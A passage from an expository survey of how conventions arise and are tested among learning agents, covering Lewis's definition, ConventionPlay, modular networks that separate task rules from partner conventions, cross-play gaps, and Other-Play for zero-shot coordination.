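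J(π, π′) ≥ min[J(π, π), J(π′, π′)] − ε

and if they belong to different conventions, then

J(π, π′) ≤ min[J(π, π), J(π′, π′)] − δ

where δ is larger than ε. So policies that share a convention do almost as well together as the weaker of them does with a copy of itself, and policies from different conventions do much worse. With ε = 1 and δ = 9, the four drivers form two conventions, {R1, R2} and {L1, L2}.

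A fifth driver who could adapt to either side would do well with all four, which would break the second condition. The October 2026 version drops both margins and lets the sets overlap. An adaptable driver can then belong to both conventions, just as a bilingual person speaks both English and French.

In practice, Sriraman and colleagues sort the policies into separate groups, for example by clustering those with similar rows in the matrix. The researcher has to specify the number of groups, using a statistical check or knowledge of the task, so the scores don't always determine how many conventions there are.

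The researchers then use the groups to train agents. They start with agents that each follow one fixed convention, then train others that can adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both kinds. It learns to try a more valuable convention for a while, see whether its partner follows, and adopt the partner's convention if not. In a repeated matching game with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, it switched after three to six steps, while agents trained with most other methods switched within three.

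Sriraman and colleagues also tested the method on meeting at one of six landmarks and on building an object with tools. For conventions that differed in value, they report a gain of 10–50% over other methods when partners could adapt and a loss of 0–5% when partners were fixed. With adaptable partners and conventions of different value, the clustering version had a normalised score of 66 in the landmark task, where the best alternative scored 54, and 54 in the building task, where the best alternative scored 14. With fixed partners, it scored 74 in one variant of the building task, and the best alternative scored 81.

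### How the definitions compare

In the table below, Boutilier's column describes the stricter conventions that depend on public evidence.

| | Lewis | Boutilier | Lerer and Peysakhovich | *ConventionPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurring problem** | Required | Agents play the same game repeatedly | Not in the definition, though training repeats the game | Not in the definition, though training repeats the task |
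| **Alternative** | Another regularity that everyone would want everyone to follow | Another joint action that is equally good | Another equilibrium | Another set of compatible policies |
| **Self-sustaining** | Yes, and each person wants the others to conform | Yes, since no joint action is better | Yes, since nobody gains by deviating alone | Not required |
| **Mutual expectation** | Required | Agents predict their partners from past play | Not required | Not required |
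| **Common knowledge** | Required | Required of the evidence that settles the convention | Not required | Not required |
| **Shared preferences** | Roughly similar | Identical | Not in the definition | Identical |

*ConventionPlay* compares policies only with others in the population, so it does not require a convention to be self-sustaining. Several policies might score 5 with each other and form a convention, even if a policy that nobody had trained would score 8 with any of them. An agent that discovered this policy would have good reason to abandon the convention.

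### Can a program without beliefs have a convention?

Boutilier's agents have something like explicit beliefs, since a count of two to one amounts to a prediction. A neural network that maps observations to actions need not contain one. If we take Lewis's references to expectation and preference literally, agents of this kind can't have conventions.

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, argue that habit can be enough for a convention. Like the Q-learners, their agents are "model-free", meaning they adjust stored values after each experience instead of planning ahead. The researchers compare this to Hume's rowers, who can find a rhythm by trial and error.

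The researchers placed 24 agents among 685 berry plants of five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it could change the colour of unripe berries by replanting them. Berries ripened faster when more plants shared their colour, so all the agents would benefit if one colour took over, but they had different favourites. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the rest preferred three other colours, in groups of five, four and four. Each group began by planting its own colour. Later the blue group and then the yellow group switched to planting red, even though they still preferred their own colours.

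Köster and colleagues measure how conventional a population is by how far its mix of berries differs from the mix they would expect if every agent pursued its own taste. In this run, 11/24 of the berries (46%) would then have been red. Like O'Connor's measure, theirs comes in degrees, but it measures how much the agents coordinate, not how easily they could have ended up with another colour.

They also found a kind of salience that works without expectations. With four groups of equal size, making one colour brighter was enough to determine which colour spread. This happened because the agents had similar networks that responded to brightness in similar ways, not because they expected each other to notice the brighter colour, as people do in Lewis's account.

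Skyrms's replicator models and his example of bacteria also support the view that conventions can form without common knowledge. So do the simulations in Barr's *Establishing conventional communication systems* (2004), in which "egocentric" agents develop a shared way of communicating by interacting in pairs.

But habits change slowly. In another experiment, Köster and colleagues drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 networks, so red had more supporters in some episodes than in others. The agents could have done better by choosing a colour to suit each group, but they didn't learn to. Similarly, a driver with Lewisian beliefs who heard that everyone would keep left from tomorrow would switch at once, whereas a model-free driver would have to learn from collisions and would never switch if it had stopped learning.

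A trained agent may therefore keep right whatever others do, like a driver who obeys the law unconditionally. But during training, keeping right earned reward only because the others did it too, and the same agents would have learned to keep left if the others had. If the question is whether the task's rules forced the behavior, this seems enough to call it a convention. The agents' beliefs matter more for predicting what they will do when their partners change.

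### What the short definition lets in

If "convention" means only "one of several equilibria", some failures to coordinate count as conventions. Two examples are the equilibrium in which Ada and Ben each toss a coin to choose a side and the pooling equilibrium in the signalling game. Lewis's condition 4 excludes both, because neither player cares whether the other conforms.

The short definition also includes failures to cooperate. In the berry experiments, populations that started with mixed colours stopped at about 58% of one colour. Every agent would have gained from more planting, but each preferred to eat berries and leave the planting to others. Köster and colleagues count this as a convention, along with the stalemate in which no colour gets ahead. Lewis would not, since each agent would prefer the others to behave differently.

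Researchers can easily overlook conflicts of interest too. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe a game in which two players choose between B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. B gives the higher total, while S is better for the worse-off player. Two companies might train their agents separately, one to maximise the total and the other to help whoever is worse off. The agents could then hold out for different equilibria and get nothing. Adding a few observations to training, as Lerer and Peysakhovich do, would show each agent what the other was doing but would not settle which should give way.

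## Can a learning agent separate a task's rules from its partner's conventions?

An agent with a new partner should keep some of its habits and drop others. Shih and colleagues built a neural network to separate the two. Following Lewis, they call behaviour *convention-dependent* if it is an arbitrary solution that a particular pair has settled on, and *rule-dependent* if the task's constraints would lead any partners to it.

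### One good arm or two

Their running example is a "contextual bandit", a game named after the slot machine. Two players see which of two contexts they are in, and each pulls one of four arms without knowing which the other will pull. They score 1 if they both pull the same good arm, and 0 otherwise. Only arm 1 is good in context A, while arms 2 and 4 are both good in context B.

Any two competent players will pull arm 1 in context A. In context B they face the same problem as the two drivers, and they may settle on arm 2 or arm 4 after a few rounds.

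Shih and colleagues describe a partner by how it turns the values of its actions into a choice. The value of a partner's action in state *s* is the best total reward the pair can still get if the learning agent responds as well as possible:

Q*ₛ*(partner's action) = max over the agent's actions of Q(*s*, agent's action, partner's action)

For the four arms, these values are 1, 0, 0, 0 in context A and 0, 1, 0, 1 in context B. A partner's convention is a function ρ that takes the state and this list of values and returns one action. Ben's function might return arm 2 in context B, while another partner's returns arm 4. Both return arm 1 in context A. "Convention" is therefore broader here than in Lewis, since ρ also returns the choices that the rules settle.

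The model predicts that Ben's convention for context B will carry over to a new task that changes only the values in context A. If arm 3 replaces arm 1 as the good arm in context A, the values in context B stay the same, so Ben's function still returns arm 2 there.

### Two modules and an average

Suppose Ada is the learning agent. Her network has one task module, which she uses with everybody, and a separate partner module for each partner. The task module takes the state *s* and produces a probability for each action, g(*a* | *s*), along with a list of numbers *z* that summarises the state. The module for partner *i* turns *z* into a second set of probabilities, gᵢ(*a* | *z*). Ada's policy with that partner is the product of the two:

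πᵢ(*a* | *s*) = g(*a* | *s*) × gᵢ(*a* | *z*) / Zᵢ

Dividing by Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They describe how Ada responds to the partner, not what the partner will do, although in the bandit she has to do the same as the partner.

Multiplying two modules does not by itself separate rules from conventions. If Ben's module puts all its weight on arm 2, Ada's policy in context B is right even if the task module gives every arm a probability of 1/4. The task module would then have nothing useful to offer with the next partner. Shih and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty during training:

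D(*s*) = Σ | g(*a* | *s*) − (1/*n*) Σ πᵢ(*a* | *s*) |

The outer sum runs over the actions and the inner sum over the *n* partners. The penalty is zero when the task module's probabilities equal the average of Ada's policies across her partners. The penalty's weight, λ, is between 0 and 0.5 in the experiments.

Shih and colleagues call this quantity a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Their formula is a sum of absolute differences. The two agree, up to a factor of two, if all pairs of different actions are treated as equally far apart. This is sensible for the arms of a bandit, where pulling a neighbouring arm is no better than pulling a distant one.

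With ten partners, the task module should learn these averages:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context A**, all ten partners on arm 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Context B**, five partners on arm 2 and five on arm 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When Ada meets an eleventh partner, she keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. If the new module begins with equal weight on every arm, her policy is the one in the table above. In context A, she pulls arm 1 immediately. In context B, she ignores arms 1 and 3, so she matches the newcomer half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and she only has to learn whether this partner pulls arm 2 or arm 4.

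Shih and colleagues reverse the procedure for a new task with old partners. They freeze the partner modules and retrain the task module with half of them. They then combine the retrained task module with the other half, which represent partners Ada has not yet worked with on the new task.

Their Lemma 1 justifies using an average. If the agent always responds to a given partner with a single action, the average response across partners is a "sufficient statistic" for the distribution of responses, meaning that it summarizes the distribution without losing information. This is because the average probability of arm 2 is then the share of partners who call for arm 2, which is also the probability that a new partner will.

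The lemma fails if responses can be random. Averages of 1/2 and 1/2 could come either from five partners who need arm 2 and five who need arm 4, or from ten partners, with Ada tossing a coin for each. One round is enough for Ada to find out what a new partner needs in the first case, but she learns nothing from it in the second.

### What 23 pairs of people did

Shih and colleagues also checked whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They recruited 23 pairs, put the partners in separate rooms and let them see each other's choice only after each try. Each pair had five tries at three training contexts and then moved to three test contexts. The table shows how many pairs matched on a good arm on the first try.

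| Context | Good arms in training | Pairs matching | Good arms in test | Pairs matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 22 of 23 | 3 | 21 of 23 |
| **B** | 3 and 4 | 9 of 23 | 1 and 2 | 11 of 23 |
| **C** | 2 and 4 | 13 of 23 | 2 and 4 | 22 of 23 |

If two players each pick one of two good arms at random, they will match half the time. About half the pairs matched in context B and in the first version of context C. In the test version of context C, which had the same good arms, nearly all the pairs matched immediately.

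Most pairs had settled on arm 2 during training, so a general preference for the left-hand arm could explain part of this. But the four pairs that had settled on arm 4 all went straight back to it in the test. This is good evidence that people remember what they settled on with a partner, at least over a few minutes and when the choice looks exactly as it did before.

### Three tests with trained agents

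The experiments with artificial agents were small by the standards of 2026. Shih and colleagues compared their network with three others. One used a single policy for all partners, one had separate modules but no penalty tying the task module to the average, and one used MAML, which trains a network to adapt after a few more training steps.

The first task was a larger bandit with four contexts and eight arms, with two good arms in one to four of the contexts. Some partners came from self-play. The researchers programmed others to stick to one good arm, and spread the choices evenly over the good arms across these partners. The network with the penalty adapted best to new partners. At λ = 0.5 its task module closely matched the correct averages, and even without the penalty it came closer than the alternatives. When the researchers moved the good arm in the contexts that had only one, the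 network also did better than the modular alternative with partners it had not yet played the altered task with.

In the second task, two players put a red block and a blue block on a 2 × 2 grid. Only the red player can see where the blocks belong, and each correct block earns 10 points. The red player moves first and can use that move as a signal. For example, the red player might put the red block in the top right corner to show that the blue one belongs in the top left, and later move the red block to its proper place. There are 24 ways to pair the four signals with the four positions. The rules determine where the red block should end up, but the meaning of its first position is a convention. The network with the penalty again adapted faster to new partners. It also did better than the modular network used for comparison when the researchers changed the rule for placing the red block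 but not the signalling problem.

The third task was a reduced version of Hanabi with one colour, five ranks and two cards in each hand. The network again did best with new partners. All the partners, four for training and four for testing, came from self-play. Shih and colleagues did not try a change of task, since it was unclear how to change the game without changing its conventions. They also could not check what the task module had learned, because it is hard to work out which actions in Hanabi are optimal.

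The researchers could therefore check the separation directly only where they already knew which choices were arbitrary. The programmed partners also met the model's assumptions by design, because they were spread evenly over the good options and kept their conventions when the task changed. These tests show that the network can separate rules from conventions when those assumptions hold.

### When every partner does the same

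Shih and colleagues base their method on the inference that if many partners take the same action in some state, that action is probably much better than the next best one, so the task's rules explain the agreement.

The strength of this inference depends on what partners would do if they had a choice. Suppose Ada thinks it equally likely that arm 2 is the only good arm and that arm 4 is good too, and then sees ten partners all pull arm 2. If partners would split evenly when both arms are good, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten would pull arm 2 in that case, so Ada can be 99.9% sure that arm 2 is the only good one. If nine in ten would pick arm 2 out of habit, that chance is 35%, and she can be only 74% sure. If all of them would pick it, she should still be 50% sure, as she was before she saw them.

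Now suppose nine of Ada's ten partners in context B pull arm 2 because it is the leftmost good arm, and the tenth pulls arm 4. The task module should learn 0.9 for arm 2 and 0.1 for arm 4. The payoffs don't favour arm 2, but the module now treats it much like arm 1 in context A. If all ten partners pulled arm 2, the module would learn 1 and 0, and its output would not show that arm 4 was also good.

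This harms Ada only when the population changes. A new partner from the same group will match her 82% of the time at the first try (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% if the task module had kept the two arms level. With partners from a group where nine in ten prefer arm 4, the figure drops to 18%. Recovering is slower too. To pull arm 4 nine times in ten, Ada needs a partner module that favours it by 81 to 1, when 9 to 1 would have been enough from an even start. (In the experiments the task module also went on learning with each new partner, which would help.)

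Lemma 1 still holds in this case, because the average correctly describes the ten partners. The mistake is to assume that a description of the partners is also a description of the rules. According to a Stanford AI Lab post about the method, the task module should give high probability to every action that could be good with some matching response from the partner. By that standard, arms 2 and 4 should get equal weight, however many partners use each. The penalty instead pulls the module towards the average, which meets that standard only if the partners are spread evenly over the good actions.

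The tenth partner alone can answer the question, though the average obscures this. When Ada and this partner pull arm 4 together, they score 1, which proves that a workable alternative exists. One success on arm 4 is as conclusive as five, so counting how often partners choose an action is the wrong way to use this evidence. If all ten partners share the habit, nobody ever pulls arm 4 and Ada gets no such evidence. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes a system called TEAMSTER that learns a model of the world separately from a model of its teammates. That separation would not help Ada either, because she would have no data on the score for arm 4.

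Shared habits of this sort are common. In the human study, 32 of the 46 participants pulled the left-hand good arm on their first try in context C, and by the fifth try 18 of the 22 pairs that agreed were choosing it. Shih and colleagues also trained their network on partners modelled on these people, and it still did best, as one would expect when the training and test partners come from the same lopsided group.

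Artificial partners can be even more alike. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that self-play converges on conventions that are arbitrary but not diverse. In the *PopGen* run where all four policies went to the west landmark, a test based on agreement among partners would have wrongly classified going west as required by the rules.

People seem to learn a community's conventions from this kind of agreement among partners. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke et al., 2021) models a speaker who starts with expectations about what words mean to people in general, adapts them to each partner, and gradually updates the general expectations with what several partners have in common. It cites an experiment in which pairs shortened their descriptions of figures over six rounds, but speakers went back to long descriptions when a new listener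 took over. In another experiment, each member of an eight-person group drew pictures for all the others in turn, and the drawings slowly converged across the group. A newcomer sees the same convention in every member of such a group, so an agent trained with ten American drivers would learn to keep right in the same way that it learned to brake.

Agreement can also arise because partners make no difference. In *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, one player can often do all the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) distinguish kitchens that require cooperation from those that only allow it, and find that agents can score well with people while barely relying on what those people do. An agent that makes the soup alone behaves the same way with every partner, even though passing onions over the counter would also have worked.

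A better test is to search directly for another convention that works. Sarkar and her co-authors train each new convention to score well with itself and badly with the conventions already found. In context B, this search would find arm 2 and then arm 4. In context A, it would find arm 1 and then fail, because a pair that avoids arm 1 scores nothing. A failed search does not prove that no alternative exists, but it is much stronger evidence than results from ten partners who never looked for one. Fukushima and Puphal describe Shih and colleagues as treating conventions as a hidden variable. Their own method avoids averaging over partners by calculating what Hanabi's rules reveal.

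Another possible test is to change the agent's history. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines an actor as convention-sensitive if changing the precedents in its memory would change its behaviour. A network like Ada's stores its precedents in its trained weights, so the test would mean retraining it with partners who all pull arm 4. In context B it would switch to arm 4, even if its first ten partners had all made the same choice. The related *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) does not count a pattern as a convention if people reproduce it because they don't know of alternatives. That exclusion seems a mistake here, because ten partners who have never tried arm 4 are still following an arbitrary habit, just as Burge's isolated society still speaks its language by convention.

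### Does one choice reveal anything about the next?

Shih and colleagues assume that an agent cannot use a partner's action in one state to predict that partner's actions in other states. Under this assumption, an agent that has learned Ben's choice in context B still has to learn his choice in context C from scratch.

Lemma 1 also considers each state separately. Suppose half of Ada's partners always take the left-hand good arm and half always take the right-hand one. The average is 1/2 for each arm in every context, just as it would be if partners chose at random each time. Ada could use a match on the left in context B to decide what to do in context C only if her partners were consistent, but the averages don't show whether they are. A partner module could learn such a pattern, since one module covers all the states, but neither the penalty nor the lemma encourages it.

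The people in the study tended to choose the same side across contexts rather than choosing afresh in each. By the fifth try, 22 pairs had settled on a good arm in both of the training contexts that had two good arms, B and C. All 16 pairs that chose the left arm in B also chose the left arm in C, and four of the six that chose the right arm in B also chose the right arm in C. If the choices in B and C were unrelated, the chance that all four pairs choosing right in C would be among those six is about 1 in 490.

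The pattern persisted when the arms changed. In the test version of context B, arms 1 and 2 replaced arms 3 and 4. Only 11 of the 23 pairs matched at first, but after some tries all 6 right-hand pairs ended up on the right and 13 of the 16 left-hand pairs ended up on the left. As Lewis pointed out, a precedent can be read in more than one way. A pair that has always pulled arm 3 in context B may have a convention of pulling arm 3 or of taking the good arm on the left, and only a new case can show which one it is.

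There is similar evidence from language. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), the partners in 151 pairs separately described abstract shapes, then played a game in which one described other shapes for the other to pick out, and finally described the first set again. After the game, partners described shapes they had never discussed more similarly than before, and their descriptions were more alike for shapes that looked more like the ones from the game. The overall increase was small, about 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The evidence was mixed on whether the increase was larger for shapes resembling those they had discussed repeatedly, so some of it may reflect a shared style of description. Even so, names attached only to single shapes would not have spread to other shapes.

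Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) dropped the assumption in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*. They trained sixteen partners from different seeds on a bandit with 1,000 states and ten arms, about three of which were good in each state. A model that described each partner with four numbers fitted their choices far better than one that used three (a loss of 22.1 against 37.9), and adding more numbers made no difference. No such short description could have captured the partners if they had chosen independently in every state.

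The new method learns a few such dimensions from recorded play and then estimates where a new partner lies on them. It predicted the right action for new partners better than a modular network based on the 2021 design. In a study where 50 people played *Overcooked* with each kind of agent, it scored 26 after adapting, significantly more than any of the four alternatives. All the agents learned by imitation, without access to the rewards, so the comparison tests the modular design more than the original training method. The results still suggest that treating a partner's choices as connected works better than treating them as separate.

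### Who is the partner, and what is the task?

In the 2021 experiments, the researchers told the agent which partner and task it had. This is reasonable for a robot that works with the same cook in the same kitchen every day, but a driver doesn't know who is in the oncoming car.

The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts recorded behaviour into partner types and learns one set of adjustments to its action scores for each type. During play, it infers which type its partner is. Adding the adjustments before converting the scores to probabilities amounts to multiplying two sets of probabilities, so the policy is again a product of a shared part and a partner part. The partner part is cruder than in the 2021 network because each type's adjustments are the same in every state.

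The agent identifies its partner's type by predicting the partner's next action under each type and giving more weight to the types that predict well. Suppose there are two types, "left" and "right", each of which predicts its own arm with probability 0.9, and both start with a weight of 1/2. After one pull of the left arm, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. After ten, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. If the partner then changed its habit, it would take ten pulls of the right arm to make the weights equal again. The agent avoids this by sharing a little of the total weight equally between the types after each step. If it shares a tenth, the "right" type never falls below 0.05, and two pulls of the right arm put it ahead.

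When the researchers swapped partners halfway through a game, an agent without this redistribution failed to adjust and earned less. In a study with 119 participants, the full agent scored significantly higher than two alternatives. But with artificial partners, it did worse than a simpler agent in a kitchen where each cook has to do a fixed part of the work.

An agent may also have to work out what the task is. According to *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), Melo and Sardinha divided the problem of joining an unfamiliar team into identifying the task, identifying the teammates' behaviour and planning a response. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) describes an agent that keeps a probability for each combination of task and teammate and updates these probabilities from its observations.

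Some combinations of rule and convention remain hard to tell apart. If Ben keeps pulling arm 2, it may be the only good arm, or he may have a habit of using it. His first pull is some evidence that arm 2 is the only good arm, since with two good arms he might have pulled the other. His next nine pulls add no evidence, because he would repeat his first choice out of habit even if another arm were good. To find out which explanation is right, Ada needs partners with different habits or a chance to try arm 4 with somebody.

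### Changing the task instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single partner and varied the task. In their simplest game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must enter different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one layout pick a convention such as "red goes up and blue goes down", and fail with agents that picked the opposite. When Jha and colleagues instead moved the squares and the starting positions at the beginning of every training game, the agents scored 0.931 with separately trained partners on a layout that none of them had seen. Perfect play would score 0.955.

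Changing the layout should remove conventions that depend on its details, since a habit of going up is little use if the squares might be anywhere. But a convention that works in every layout, such as preferring the square on the left, could survive. The high score could therefore mean that the agents watched each other and adjusted, or that they had all learned the same way of breaking ties.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that conventions survive training on many layouts. The study used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many layouts coped with new goal positions when their partners were familiar, but did worse with new partners. When both partners and positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with a variety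 of both.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much partners disagree in each state of *Overcooked*. Their measure is the entropy of the partners' average policy minus the average entropy of their individual policies. For the bandit, it would give 1 bit when five partners pull arm 2 and five pull arm 4, and 0.47 bits when they split nine to one. Ten partners who each toss a coin would score 0, so this measure distinguishes them from a divided group, which the average in Lemma 1 cannot do. But ten partners with the same habit would also score 0, as would ten partners who have only one good arm to pull.

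In one ring-shaped kitchen, some of the self-play partners preferred to go round clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to work with both kinds in unfamiliar kitchens by having it predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does as well as on how the kitchen works. In a study with 73 people, the agent scored higher than the five others tested.

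The agent's internal summary of the game also contained information about its partner. A simple classifier could use it to tell whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the game went on. But the stage of training indicates the partner's skill, not its convention, since a beginner and an expert may both go clockwise. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the summary captured what a particular partner intended to do, and they left it to future work to separate information about the partner from information about the environment.

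## What does it show when separately trained agents fail to coordinate?

Researchers use coordination failures between separately trained agents as evidence of convention. For example, a driving agent trained only with partners who keep right will crash when it meets one trained to keep left. To test for such failures, researchers train the same program several times from different random seeds, pair agents from different runs, and compare these *cross-play* scores with self-play scores, where agents are paired with partners from their own run. If the cross-play scores are much lower, researchers usually conclude that each run has produced its own conventions.

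Suppose three training runs each produce an Ada and a Ben for the driving game. Both agents learn to keep right in runs 1 and 2, and to keep left in run 3.

| | Ben from run 1 | Ben from run 2 | Ben from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada from run 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ada from run 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ada from run 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. If there are *S* runs, and J(*i*, *j*) is the score of an Ada from run *i* with a Ben from run *j*, then

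SP = (1/*S*) × Σ J(*i*, *i*)

XP = 1/(*S*(*S* − 1)) × Σ J(*i*, *j*), summed over all pairs where *i* ≠ *j*

gap = SP − XP

Here SP is 1, XP is 2/6 and the gap is 2/3. With many runs split evenly between left and right, the gap would be close to 1/2. But with only three runs, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three land on the same side and the gap is 0.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how to train agents that will meet only once, with no time to adapt to each other. They imagine several firms building self-driving cars that must deal with one another in traffic. The firms can't coordinate on what each car will do, but they can choose a common training method. They therefore ask, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

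Their main example has two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise, and the levers have no labels that both can see. They can only guess, which scores 0.1 on average. If a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9, both can pull that lever and score 0.9 every time, whereas guessing among the other nine scores 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. The odd lever remains the better choice for strangers as long as a match on it is worth more than 1/9.

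Self-play never leads to this choice, because a pair that trains together can do better with any of the other nine. Over 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1 with the partners they trained with but failed when paired with agents from other training runs.

### Relabelling the game

The nine equal levers are interchangeable because the game has a *symmetry*, a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged. Let φ be a relabelling that pairs the old labels with the new ones, one to one. It is a symmetry if these equations hold for every state *s*, next state *s*′, joint action *a* and observation *o*:

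P(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

R(φ(*s*), φ(*a*), φ(*s*′)) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

O(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = O(*o* | *s*, *a*)

P is the probability of reaching the next state, R is the reward, and O is the probability of an agent's observation. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of the driving game, and swapping two of the equal levers is a symmetry of the lever game. Swapping one of the equal levers with the 0.9 lever is not a symmetry, because it changes the rewards. In Hanabi, all 120 ways of reordering the five colours are symmetries.

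A symmetry also turns one policy into another, so "always pull lever 3" might become "always pull lever 7". If we relabel Ada's and Ben's policies in the same way, the new pair scores exactly what the old pair did. We can therefore use a symmetry to construct the alternative that Sarkar and colleagues had to search for by training. If the original Ada fails with the relabelled Ben, the first pair's habit has an alternative that works just as well but is incompatible with it.

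Hu and colleagues built their training method, Other-Play, on this fact. Each training game has three steps:

1. The program picks a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent sees the game and acts in it through its own relabelling, so Ada's lever 3 may be Ben's lever 7.
3. The agents receive the usual reward, and the program updates their policies as in self-play.

In effect, training looks for the policies π that maximise

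average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies. An agent that always pulls the same equal lever now has a partner who may pull any of the nine, so it averages 1/9. The 0.9 lever is the same lever under every symmetry and always earns 0.9, so training settles on it. Agents trained this way scored 0.9 with their own partners and with strangers.

Other-Play does not help the two drivers. The two sides of the road are mirror images, so every policy scores 1/2 with a randomly relabelled partner. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the same difficulty for two agents who must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops the agents from always picking green, but gives them no other way to choose. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner's attention was during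 the seven steps before the choice. These agents did better with partners they had not trained with than agents that had only Other-Play.

Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi by relabelling the colours. They added it to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then a leading self-play method, with and without an extra task of predicting whether each card was playable. They trained twelve agents of each kind, using four network designs and three seeds.

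| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| **SAD with the extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The extra task narrowed the gap more than Other-Play did, although the task has nothing to do with symmetry. Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they kept their points even if they lost all three lives.

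These good results from 2020 haven't always held up. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues added Other-Play to three methods and got lower average cross-play scores each time. For SAD, the score fell from 14.12 to 11.35, with standard errors of about 0.9.

Relabelling colours also leaves some conventions unchanged. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change this rule, so Other-Play does not discourage it, even though "play your first card" could have worked as well.

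### Is the odd lever a convention?

Other-Play is supposed to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, but pulling the 0.9 lever can itself be a convention by Lewis's definition. It can be one if Ada and Ben pull that lever regularly, each because the other does. Lewis also requires an alternative that they could have followed for the same reason, and each of the other nine levers is one. If they had both been pulling lever 3, for example, each would have wanted the other to continue, and they would have earned more.

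The lower payoff makes the odd lever salient. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from Schelling's focal points, which depend on knowledge from outside the game, such as what people know about Grand Central Station. A stranger can find the odd lever from the payoffs alone, but pulling it works only if the partner is also looking for the odd one out. A partner who assumes that everyone will aim for the highest payoff will guess among the other nine.

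In other games, Other-Play leads to a choice that isn't a convention at all. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give this example, in which both players receive the number shown:

| | Ben picks 1 | Ben picks 2 | Ben picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Ada picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
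| **Ada picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Strangers who guess between the first two options average 0, so Other-Play favours the third. If Ada picks the third option, she gets 1 whatever Ben does, so she has no reason to care whether he picks it too. Picking the third option therefore fails Lewis's condition 4, as hunting hares did. Agents trained with Other-Play have no gap in both games, but they depend on each other to make the same choice only in the lever game.

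### An agreement between designers

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned Hu and colleagues' question into a game between designers. Each designer receives the same task with its labels shuffled, trains a pair of agents and sends one of them to play with the other designer's agent. In this *label-free coordination game*, each designer's move is to choose a learning algorithm. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find one algorithm to recommend to every designer.

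Treutlein and colleagues showed that Hu and colleagues' argument that Other-Play is the best choice fails if Other-Play has several best policies that don't work together. In their example, two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the agents guess and average 0 in the first round. If they mismatch, they guess again. If they match, they can coordinate again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns them 1 in the second round after a match, so their second-round average is 1/2. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they mismatch after every first-round match and average −1/2. Relabelling the levers can't favour either plan, because it doesn't change whether an agent repeats or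 switches.

| | Ben's designer trains a repeater | Ben's designer trains a switcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's designer trains a repeater** | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Ada's designer trains a switcher** | −1/2 | 1/2 |

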